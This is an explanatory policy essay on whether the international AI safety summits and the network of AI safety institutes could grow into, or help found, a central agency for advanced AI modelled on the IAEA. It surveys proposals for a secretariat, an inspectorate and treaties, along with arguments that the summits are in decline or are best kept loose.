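# Whether the AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes can grow into a central agency

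## What the summits, the safety institutes and a central agency are

The AI summits are a series of meetings between governments about artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted later summits, and Geneva will host one in June 2027. AI safety institutes are government technical offices that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. "Advanced" (or "frontier") systems are those that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. In November 2024, ten of these offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network and the British and American institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

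Neither the summit series nor the Network has a charter or a permanent independent office to run it. Some people in AI policy still hope that one or both will become a central international agency for AI, or at least help to create one. Others think both are already weakening, and some would rather keep them loosely organized. Governments set up less in 2023 and 2024 than headlines at the time suggested.

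### How the summits and the Network began

The British government hosted about 150 ministers, heads of government, company executives, academics and campaigners at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and writing national policies in light of it. They also promised to support an international network of scientific research on the subject and to meet again in 2024. The declaration created no new organisation, set no budget and imposed no duty precise enough for a signatory to breach. Signatories would cooperate through "existing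 international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future summits.

The summit's more concrete results were outside the declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain used the meeting to launch the world's first AI Safety Institute. It also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a report on the state of the science. On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. TIME later reported that the United States announced its own institute at the same summit. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and Singapore had followed by the next spring, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit.

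Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed an annex to its main declaration, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not sign. The signatories listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. On the network itself, they stated only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), used firmer language, describing an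 agreement to launch one.

The launch came six months later in San Francisco, on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US Departments of Commerce and State as hosts. The ten founding members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) they described the new body as "intended to be a forum that brings together technical expertise". They named four areas of work:

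- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with the members sharing relevant results;
- testing, where they would work towards common best practices and might run joint exercises;
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion, by which they meant giving information and tools to countries in all regions.

Each of the four includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The American institute was the Network's first chair. At the launch, the members were still discussing the Network's governance, its structure and how often to meet, according to a fact sheet that the US standards agency, NIST (2024), issued for the occasion.

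### What a central agency has that a meeting lacks

A central agency would be a standing international organisation for advanced AI with its own staff, budget and charter, and some powers that states have given it. A summit has none of these after it ends. A network of national offices has staff and money, sometimes a lot of it (the UK institute began with £100 million), but these belong to the member offices, each of which answers to its own government.

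The usual example of such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, gives every member one vote in a General Conference that meets each year. A Board of Governors appoints a Director General for a four-year term, with the Conference's approval. The Director General and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. Members share the running costs on a scale that the Conference sets, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists proposed contributions for 2026 of about €439 million across 180 member states, including about €172 million for safeguards, the agency's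 word for its verification work.

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have the agency's safeguards in mind. The agency may send inspectors to states that have accepted safeguards, with "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, which must tell the UN Security Council. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

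A secretariat is the office that runs an international body between meetings, keeps its records and follows up its decisions. It is much smaller than an agency, though people often confuse the two. Every agency needs a secretariat, but a body with no powers can have one too. Giving the AI summits a secretariat would be a real change, but they would still fall far short of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

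### Six tests of institutional thickness

Most international bodies fall somewhere between a one-off meeting and the IAEA. A useful way to place them is by institutional thickness, meaning how much of a body would remain after a change of host or government. The six components of thickness are standing staff, a budget of its own, written rules, fixed membership, a continuing agenda and delegated powers.

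Summits need staff to keep track of what earlier meetings promised. The best guide to the options is Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo with thirty authors, one of whom, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. Their example of a light arrangement is the G7, the club of large rich democracies. Its small administrative team changes with each presidency, so record-keeping is irregular and knowledge is lost. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has a permanent secretariat that keeps track of past commitments.

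A body funded by its host lasts only as long as the host stays interested. The IAEA meets the budget test because its members owe contributions whoever is in office. The Network did not meet it at its launch, because it had no common fund. Its members and their partners announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text that AI generates), but NIST's breakdown shows separate pledges by the American aid agency, Australia's science agency, a Korean government programme and several philanthropies. Even a body with a budget can run short of cash. In June 2026 the EU expressed alarm in a statement to the IAEA's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the agency's members had not yet paid.

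Written rules settle in advance who hosts, who votes and how the rules can change, which otherwise depends on whoever is chairing. The annual UN climate conferences move from country to country, but they are held under a treaty, and its secretariat organises each one. The AI summits have had no such treaty or written rules. Velasco and colleagues describe the choice of host as ad hoc and want a bidding procedure that selects hosts two years ahead.

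Membership is the easiest of the six to check. The G7 has a fixed membership, as its name indicates. At the AI summits, the host has decided whom to invite. Britain invited 28 participants to Bletchley, and France was expecting more than 90 countries in Paris when the memo came out. Because the participants change, a promise made at one summit may never come up again at the next. The Network does better, with ten named members.

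The host of each AI summit sets the agenda, so a topic may be dropped if the next host does not care about it. The agenda has changed with every host since Seoul. In the European Union, by contrast, three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme, and each then adds its own priorities.

Delegated powers are the hardest test and distinguish an agency from a well-run conference. A body passes if its members have agreed to let it do something to or for them without their deciding each case, as the IAEA can when it sends inspectors. The summit series fails outright because, according to Velasco and colleagues, it is a forum for dialogue and consensus without decision-making authority. Even delegated powers depend on states honouring them. The IAEA has had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, according to an AFP report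 reproduced in nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, was still urging Iran to let it in.

A thin body can still be useful. The G7 has almost no staff and no power to order anyone to do anything, yet heads of government have attended its meetings since the 1970s. Such a body can do a lot while the governments behind it support it, but it cannot continue without that support. This seems a serious weakness for a body meant to watch over a technology for decades.

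### Three ways to get from here to an agency

The question of whether the summits and the Network could become a central agency combines at least three questions, which can have different answers.

The most obvious way for the summit series or the Network to become an agency is to acquire staff, then rules, then powers. Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path. Normally countries sign a treaty, the treaty creates an organisation, and the organisation's secretariat then holds conferences. The AI summits began with the conferences. That made them cheap and quick to start, but members still have to negotiate what they owe each other, which is difficult and may be harder with a larger group and a longer list of issues. Velasco and colleagues recommend only a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, and expressly want to avoid "a full-blown bureaucracy".

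An existing organisation could also absorb the Network or the summits, as has already happened once in this field. France and Canada started the Global Partnership on AI as a separate initiative for responsible AI development. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich market economies, now hosts it and acts as its secretariat. A host would bring staff, a payroll and working procedures, but also its own membership. China does not belong to the OECD, so a summit series that moved there would gain continuity but might lose China's participation. Absorption does not in itself confer any powers, so it leads towards a central agency only if the host has the powers of one or is about to get them.

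In the case of supply, somebody else sets up the agency, and the summits and the Network provide people and methods for it. The Network's first joint exercise suggests what they might hand over. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on general knowledge, invented facts and abilities in several languages. NIST reported that they found small differences in method could affect the results. This would cripple an inspectorate, because a state or a company could dispute any verdict by running the test slightly differently. An agency that could hire people who had already worked through the problem would start years ahead, whether or not the Network still existed by then.

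Summits can also supply ideas. Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the summit launch a working group on whether advanced AI needs new international institutions. If it had done so and the group had concluded that they were needed, the summits would have helped to found an agency without becoming one.

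So showing that the summits and institutes won't grow into an agency tells us very little about whether they could supply one. The summits could stop after Geneva and the Network could never get a charter, and some years later an alarming incident could still push governments into a treaty. The new organisation would need several hundred people who know how to test a frontier model, and the institutes are one of the few places in government where it could find them. Alternatively, the summits could meet every year with growing crowds while the institutes lost their engineers to industry, leaving very little to hand over to an agency. Summit communiqués are therefore mostly evidence about growth, while the institutes' staffing and test methods are mostly evidence about supply.

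### Why names and declarations are weak evidence

Optimists often cite the declarations, and pessimists the disappearance of the word "safety". Both have some value as evidence, but both are matters of wording, which takes a government little effort to produce.

The Network's founding shows that signing a statement is an imperfect guide to who takes part in what follows. Eleven parties signed the statement in Seoul, and within six months the Network had ten founding members. Nine of them were signatories. Germany and Italy had signed but were not founding members, while Kenya was a founding member but had not signed. No party had publicly changed its mind in the meantime.

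A summit can also produce solid results when its declaration commits governments to little. Britain set up a testing institute at the Bletchley summit, though nothing in the Bletchley Declaration obliged it to. Rather than the text, Garfinkel and colleagues suggest watching whether governments send their most senior people, how much work they put into the negotiations beforehand, and whether they sign up to anything bold. They argue that international forums commonly become less productive with time. Participants notice each other's effort, so when some do less, others do too, and the series could "sputter out". Even then, it could go on issuing declarations for years.

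Names pose a similar difficulty. A new name shows what a government wants to advertise, which can matter for recruitment and diplomacy, but it does not show whether the same people still run the same tests on the same models. The name "International Atomic Energy Agency", for example, does not mention inspections, though Article XII of the agency's Statute provides for inspectors. A staff list, a budget line or a rule that binds the next host would be stronger evidence than any name of whether an institution has changed or stayed the same.

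### Where the views part

People who have looked at the same record still disagree, and mostly about five things.

One question is whether anything of substance passes from one summit to the next, or whether each host in effect starts again. Another is whether the institutes, under their new names, still do work that an agency could use. These are largely questions of fact.

Whether a central staff is needed is more a matter of judgement. Ten national offices that exchange methods may be enough, and a headquarters might cost money and deter governments that were happy to attend a forum. But promises tend to lapse when nobody has the job of following them up. Precedent is also disputed, because some conferences and loose networks have become organisations and others have not, and it is far from clear which the AI summits resemble.

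The last is great-power support. Under its Statute, the IAEA could come into being only once eighteen states had ratified, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. For an agency for advanced AI, fewer states would be on such a list. The United States was the Network's first chair, and China has been outside the Network from the start.

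## The case for building an agency out of the summits and the Network

Not everyone who wants to build on the summits and the Network wants a central agency. The best-known plan, a memo by Velasco and colleagues, would give the summits a small permanent staff. Smaller teams of researchers have gone further, describing how the testing institutes could lead to an International AI Agency with inspectors, or to a treaty requiring governments to halt work on any model the institutes judged dangerous. The case for an agency draws on all of these proposals.

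### A small staff for the summits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo just before the Paris summit of February 2025. Velasco and colleagues included researchers at several Chinese institutions and two Google DeepMind employees, and they said that signing did not commit them to every recommendation. They thought the first two summits had gone well, but that this had depended on hosts who could organise a complicated event quickly and win promises from their guests. The first hosts also knew a good deal about advanced AI, and later ones might not.

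The memo compares three ways to staff the series. Light coordination leaves almost everything to the host, perhaps with a small working group, as in the G7 and the G20. It is cheap and lets the host react quickly to events, but it gets harder as the number of participants grows. In a hybrid arrangement, a core team stays on between summits and works with people appointed by each host, who still shapes the agenda and the guest list. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the OECD's work for the G20, which they concede is controversial. A formal secretariat would be independent of any host, with its own money, staff and procedures. It would provide the most continuity and could follow up on promises from a neutral position. But governments would first have to negotiate and fund it, and governments outside the organisation that housed it might not trust it.

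Velasco and colleagues recommend the hybrid. The core team's resources and official mandate could grow as the summits took on more work or members, without the team becoming a full bureaucracy. They do not propose a central agency, and their core team would have no power over any state or company.

The memo also proposes splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and countries could qualify for it through their AI capabilities, their jurisdiction over leading developers or their regulation, among other things. Track 2 would be open to a much wider group and would discuss how AI could serve the public. The memo lists sixteen possible members of Track 1, including the United States, China and the EU, and would admit the leading companies as observers. The list includes all ten of the Network's founding members except Kenya, the only African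 one. The split is meant to let a small group reach agreements without closing the summits to everybody else. This partly answers criticism of very large summits, such as Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which predicted little progress on international governance at New Delhi and argued that smaller and regional gatherings had better prospects.

Track 1 countries would vote on bids to host, and the summit would rotate between regions. The past, present and next hosts would form a "troika" to plan together and pass on what they had learned. A Track 1 committee would keep a multi-year roadmap, and a technical meeting between summits would check progress on earlier promises. Each host would still have the final say over what its own summit produced.

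This is a cautious version of the "reverse" path. Velasco and colleagues see an advantage in holding the meetings first, because governments can learn to trust each other and find out whether the summits are useful before they pay for an office. They also suspect that the early summits attracted heads of government partly because each host could shape the event to suit itself. Too many rules might drive those leaders away.

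The memo's timetable allowed six months to name the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat. In July 2026, about eighteen months later, ten of the original authors and four new ones published an update, *One Year Later*. Velasco and colleagues reported that the series had grown and had hosts announced through 2028, but still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. They now worried that growing public engagement might crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

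So they were repeating most of their original requests. The exception is hosting. New Delhi has hosted, Geneva is next and a host has been announced for 2028, so the three hosts could now form a troika if they want to. Swiss officials have said that the United Arab Emirates and Japan are both interested in hosting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

### A secretariat for the Network

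Shortly before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) made a similar proposal. It described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body itself, and called for a small secretariat. The secretariat would have permanent posts, probably for the British and American institutes, and one to three more that would rotate among the other full members. A common fund could help pay for it. Countries just starting to work on AI safety could join as associates without a vote.

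*Safer together* (2024), by the think tank The Future Society, considers where such an office should sit. If it rotated among members, it would lose knowledge at each move. A permanent home in one country would solve that, but other members might suspect the host of running it for its own benefit. The UN or the OECD could provide legal immunity and a way of sharing costs in proportion to national income, but they would probably be slower, pay less attention to the risks of the most advanced systems and find it harder to work with AI companies. Difficulty working with companies would be a serious drawback if an existing organisation absorbed the Network, since much of the institutes' usefulness comes from their access to companies' models.

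### Proposals that go further

The fullest route from these bodies to an agency comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the Oxford Martin memo, proposes four institutions that would support one another:

- national regulation of the largest training runs, which governments would identify by the amount of computation involved;
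- an International AI Agency to bring the national rules into line, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI;
- a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards;
- a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies to train the most advanced models.

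The agency would develop in five stages. First, the institutes test a new generation of frontier models, which Belfield expected them to do during 2025. The Network then builds secure ways to share data and run tests together. Next, governments use the summits to turn the resulting practice into common safeguards, preferably with help from a permanent secretariat. The fourth stage is monitoring, and the fifth is trial inspections of data centres. Governments would not have to decide at the outset that they want an agency. If the institutes agree on how to test for a particular danger, and each country writes that method into its own rules, the result is in effect an international standard. Belfield thinks the process could take years or decades.

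*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would give the institutes themselves much more authority. Development above a certain threshold of computation could continue only while the risks stayed acceptable. The abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but the detailed provisions are weaker. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, approve how often tests took place during development, and judge the results. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to enforce a pause.

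The treaty would delegate a lot of power without creating a central agency. Scholefield and colleagues say only that an international institution might be useful for carrying out inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. They also expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The treaty would then depend heavily on American officials judging American companies and Chinese officials judging Chinese ones. Scholefield and colleagues want both countries in the treaty, but note that China has no official national institute, only several bodies that together do similar work.

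The most recent call for an agency is also the most explicit about using existing institutions. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that an International AI Agency "would not start from scratch", because the Network is already developing shared approaches to measurement. The agency would host that work globally and help poorer governments build their own expertise. It would not license every model, and they do not mention inspectors. Both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI and want the UN involved, but they would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for a universal treaty.

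Together these proposals support a four-step argument. First, an agency needs trust, shared methods and trained staff before it can work. Second, the summits and the Network supply them. Third, a small office can grow into a larger one. Fourth, governments will want the larger one as AI becomes more dangerous. None of the proposals defends all four steps in quite this form, though Belfield's comes closest.

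### Whether the groundwork has to come first

An agency may not need settled methods before it is founded. The IAEA's members agreed on its statute in 1956, and the agency worked out most of its methods afterwards. Belfield recounts that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for its inspections came in the early 1970s, some thirteen years after its founding. Governments could likewise found an AI agency now and let it train its own inspectors.

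But thirteen years is a long time in AI, where Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. AI testers also have nothing as definite to measure as the physical material nuclear inspectors had to account for. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's view that its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes also found in the Network's first joint exercise that small differences in method can alter a result, so an agency without agreed methods would struggle to defend its findings. An AI agency would therefore probably need groundwork to be useful within a few years of opening, even though not every international organisation does.

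### What the summits and the Network can supply

The best evidence of what the institutes can do is that the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Scholefield and colleagues take this as proof that public bodies can audit frontier models and share information across borders.

Adan and colleagues explain why that may be hard to extend. Institutes can easily share their testing software, their views on which models to test or their definition of an AI incident. But they have good reason to hold back details of how a model works, or techniques for bringing out its full abilities, because a rival could use them to build a more powerful model. Companies may also offer less access if they know many governments will see the results. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack touch on national security, so some governments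 will share them only with countries they already trust with intelligence. An inspectorate would need much of the information that governments and companies are most reluctant to share.

Their answer is to start with the harmless material and build secure channels for the rest, as the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, has done for national financial intelligence units. This seems realistic for methods and staff but less convincing for trust. Britain and the United States were close intelligence partners long before they had AI institutes, so their joint tests are weak evidence of whether the United States would share the same results with China.

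The biggest gap is China, which attends the summits, where no testing is done, but does not belong to the Network, whose members do the testing. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might feel excluded and disengage if the summits relied heavily on the Network. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls and Western fears of spying. Such an agency could draw on the Network almost as it stands, but it could not check what Chinese developers were doing.

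### From an office to an agency

Governments could let a summit office grow from five people to fifty without giving up anything important, but they would have to give up a good deal before it could demand a company's test results or inspect a data centre. Inspections are especially hard to negotiate. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets.

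Belfield replies by dividing the jump into smaller steps. The monitors would begin by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and would compare those policies with the institutes' findings. Later they could use cryptographic methods to monitor chips remotely without seeing what the chips were computing. Visits would come last, and inspectors might check only a random selection of chips for signs of tampering. An intermediate option, which Belfield credits to Robert Trager and others, is for an international body to certify whole countries rather than inspect firms.

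The early steps look well within the reach of a small office, and may not even need one, since Partnership on AI, a non-profit, commits in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to tracking the promises made at the summits. The remote checks are harder, because they are the first step that requires a company or a state to let an outsider in. Belfield expects access to advanced chips to persuade them. That might work, but only the few countries that make the chips and their parts can withhold them, and no summit secretariat could do so on their behalf. The plan also assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed this.

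### Where the demand would come from

Belfield expects some of the demand to come from the early steps. Once several countries regulate frontier AI, each has a reason to check that the others are not undercutting it, and companies would rather deal with one set of tests than a dozen. The tests might also help answer a standard objection to the IAEA comparison, that the main powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. If several institutes found that a model made biological weapons much easier to build, governments would have something definite to agree on.

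Scholefield and colleagues are less hopeful. They think people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want companies to be required to report incidents so that the evidence reaches the public. Chesterman and Hall regard waiting for a crisis as a failure in itself.

Greater danger could also lead governments to keep their best systems and test results secret, or to prefer a new body to the summits and the Network. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. Chesterman and Hall welcomed the idea as better than nothing but complained that it left out the UN. Wide attendance at the summits doesn't prove that governments want an agency. Although 86 countries backed the New Delhi declaration, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete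 commitments.

The most important concession by Velasco and colleagues is that securing lasting political will is the main difficulty and will matter more than any particular institutional design. If they are right, no arrangement of tracks and troikas will produce an agency that the major powers do not want.

The strongest case for building on these bodies is that a core team costs little and would make the summits better organised even if governments never want an agency. If governments do decide to create one, perhaps in a hurry after a disaster, they will already have a list of likely members, tests that several countries use, and officials who know each other.

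Preparing for an agency does not settle which countries would have to join it. Chesterman and Hall think that countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin without waiting for the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both powers to be effective. A coalition of middle powers could open an office and agree on tests, but most of the leading developers would be outside its jurisdiction.

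## The case that they are in decline, and the case for keeping them loose

Plans to build an agency out of the summits and the Network depend on both lasting and continuing to address the dangers of advanced AI. Many people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit stopped believing this would happen in February 2025, when Paris hosted the third summit. Others doubt the plans for a different reason. They think governments should keep these arrangements loose, because a forum without powers can win cooperation that an agency would deter.

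### The critics after Paris and New Delhi

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, is one of the fullest accounts of the decline. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected Paris to respect the process that began at Bletchley, even if priorities shifted, but discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to talk about security threats or companies' safety plans had to hire hotel rooms around the city. The organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, in a back room.

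Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next summit back toward extreme risks. He argued that mixing them with investment and social inclusion would confuse all of these topics and produce watered-down results. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, run with technical and security experts. The British and American institutes could start this work, and the Network could perhaps help bring in allies later. On this view, the summits may do little more to help create an agency, but the institutes could still grow into one.

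Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet were less ready to give up on the summits. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (RUSI, 2025), they called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risks worldwide. They pointed out that companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme included no follow-up. They would first try splitting the summits into two tracks, as Velasco and colleagues had proposed, and would look for a new forum only if that failed.

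The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had thought the summits were perhaps the most promising step towards international coordination on AI safety, but after Paris he wrote "It's over" in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Some of the people closest to the series were also disappointed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity" in a statement to Euronews (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, said much the same, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

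A year later, after the New Delhi summit, Anda Bologa compared the summit declarations in *AI Summitry*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis. Bologa reports that the Bletchley text repeats the words "risk" and "safety", while the New Delhi text contains neither and mentions only that "potential security aspects remain important". Bologa expects the countries that can offer computing power, training or finance to set future agendas.

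Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also describe a move away from governance and safety, but their main complaint is about who was heard. They argue that technology companies set much of the tone in New Delhi, while the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives attended. They want more people involved in planning the next summit, whereas several of the critics who miss Bletchley's focus want fewer, so a host could hardly satisfy both.

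### How well the decline argument holds up

The critics share an argument that none of them sets out in full. In their view, a summit series with no permanent staff takes on the priorities of each host, and recent hosts have cared more about investment and access to AI than about its dangers. They think governments have dropped the word "safety" because they are withdrawing their support, and that a forum that loses its focus will struggle to regain it.

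Hardly anyone disputes the host's influence. An Atlantic Council analyst wrote that the host's commitment, resources and priorities determine whether a summit succeeds. But Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the change in Paris to a rapid realignment of political priorities, which many in the field had underestimated, so the lack of staff may not have been the problem. A permanent secretariat could have kept the companies' promises on the agenda, but it could not have stopped the American vice-president, JD Vance, from announcing that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

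Attention has also shifted. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in New Delhi, said in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that "the worst has not come true". Whether the shift is a loss depends on what the summits are for. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* welcomed the neglect of what it called far-fetched risks, and regretted only that Britain and the United States had not confirmed the change by signing the final statement. People who hold this view have no reason to want the Bletchley agenda restored, or an agency to enforce it.

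The summits' names are weaker evidence of decline. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* notes that all three summits after Bletchley dropped "Safety" from their titles, and treats this as a sign of changed priorities. But one of those three was Seoul, where sixteen companies made the most concrete safety promises of the series.

Whether the summits can regain their lost focus on safety is harder to judge. The New Delhi summit partly restored it by making safety the subject of one of seven working groups, and Singh insisted that the security of frontier models was still under discussion. But Alanoca and Okolo observe that events on the fringes of the summits have become more formal meeting places for researchers in AI ethics and safety. Some of these researchers are among the people most likely to press for a return to safety, and they may decide that they no longer need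 the main summit.

### The replies: more countries and a safer name

Defenders of the wider agenda say it brought in people the first summits had left out. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI and sat on the steering committee for Paris, wrote in the organisation's *The AI Action Summit* that "widening the aperture" had drawn in thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, and Bologa notes that Russia was among them. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the move from safety to spreading AI more widely reflects what much of the world wants. Many governments fear that costs and rules will shut them out of the technology altogether.

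There is also a safety case for breadth. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance told Transformer that work on AI safety had not properly included poorer countries. A global agency would eventually need those countries as members. But Bologa thinks the declaration attracted so many signatures because it created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

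The Network's new name can be defended in a similar way. A government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still support "measurement science", and a dull technical label may help the engineers carry on. The American record fits this. The US centre hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said that it would keep taking part while advocating "for U.S. interests". The UK institute (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

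But the label may have protected the work partly by narrowing it. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that a computer can run and mark, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out adversarial attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and how to interpret the results. The members say that new testers will probably start with automated tests, and that later documents may cover the rest. That is a reasonable place to begin, but an agency's inspectors would mostly need the material the guidance leaves out.

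### The argument for a small forum with a niche

The first argument for keeping the summits loose is that ministers and chief executives get more invitations than they can accept. Before the Paris summit, Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, listed some of the competing events: the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and annual AI meetings at the OECD and two UN agencies. The most senior people will come to the AI summits only if something happens there that does not happen elsewhere.

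Velasco therefore proposed a niche for the summits. They would give companies and civil society groups a real part and deal mainly with advanced AI, which no other major forum had made its focus. Their agenda would stay close to the work of the safety institutes, which could advise the summits and use them to agree on joint research, common tests or a plan for responding to new dangers.

The main argument for keeping the summits loose is that they give companies a place. Velasco argues that a meeting centred on states, such as the G7 or G20, could not have produced the promises that firms made in Seoul. Those promises were voluntary, and it seems unlikely that sixteen competing companies would have made them so quickly to a body that could punish them for breaking their word.

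Much the same goes for governments. In January 2025 Dennis, Clifford and colleagues noted in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the series was the only AI forum outside the UN in which China considered itself a founding member. They thought the UN poorly suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers, and they warned that asking for too much too soon could drive participants away. The American position in New Delhi supports that warning. Brookings notes that the United States endorsed soft commitments there but rejected binding rules and new international bodies, so a summit that tried to become an agency would probably lose American participation.

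Velasco's essay, like the later Oxford Martin memo, recommends more continuity between summits, but Velasco would keep the obligations loose. The weakness of voluntary promises is that a host can ignore them, as Campos and Touzet saw in Paris.

A niche forum also excludes some countries. Velasco asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has hardly any AI industry. The question is fair, but the excluded countries would have to live with whatever the small group decided. Chatham House has suggested a way round this called "splintering to scale", in which small expert or regional gatherings would develop and test solutions, and large summits would spread the ones that worked. Its analyst admitted that small gatherings can reproduce existing inequalities of power, and that a crisis might arrive before the process had got very far.

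### The academic case for many centres

Political scientists make a more general version of the argument. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared water and fisheries, found that many overlapping bodies could look after a common resource without one authority in charge, an arrangement she called polycentric. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a network of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations may suit a fast-changing technology better than a hierarchy. Much of the research that compares AI with nuclear technology tends towards a similar view. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and found that many advised against copying any single institution and several proposed combining functions from different ones.

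*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) covers both sides of the question, drawing on the history of trade and environmental agreements. Large bodies are slow to negotiate. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. According to the paper, progress is especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know more than governments do, both of which are true of AI.

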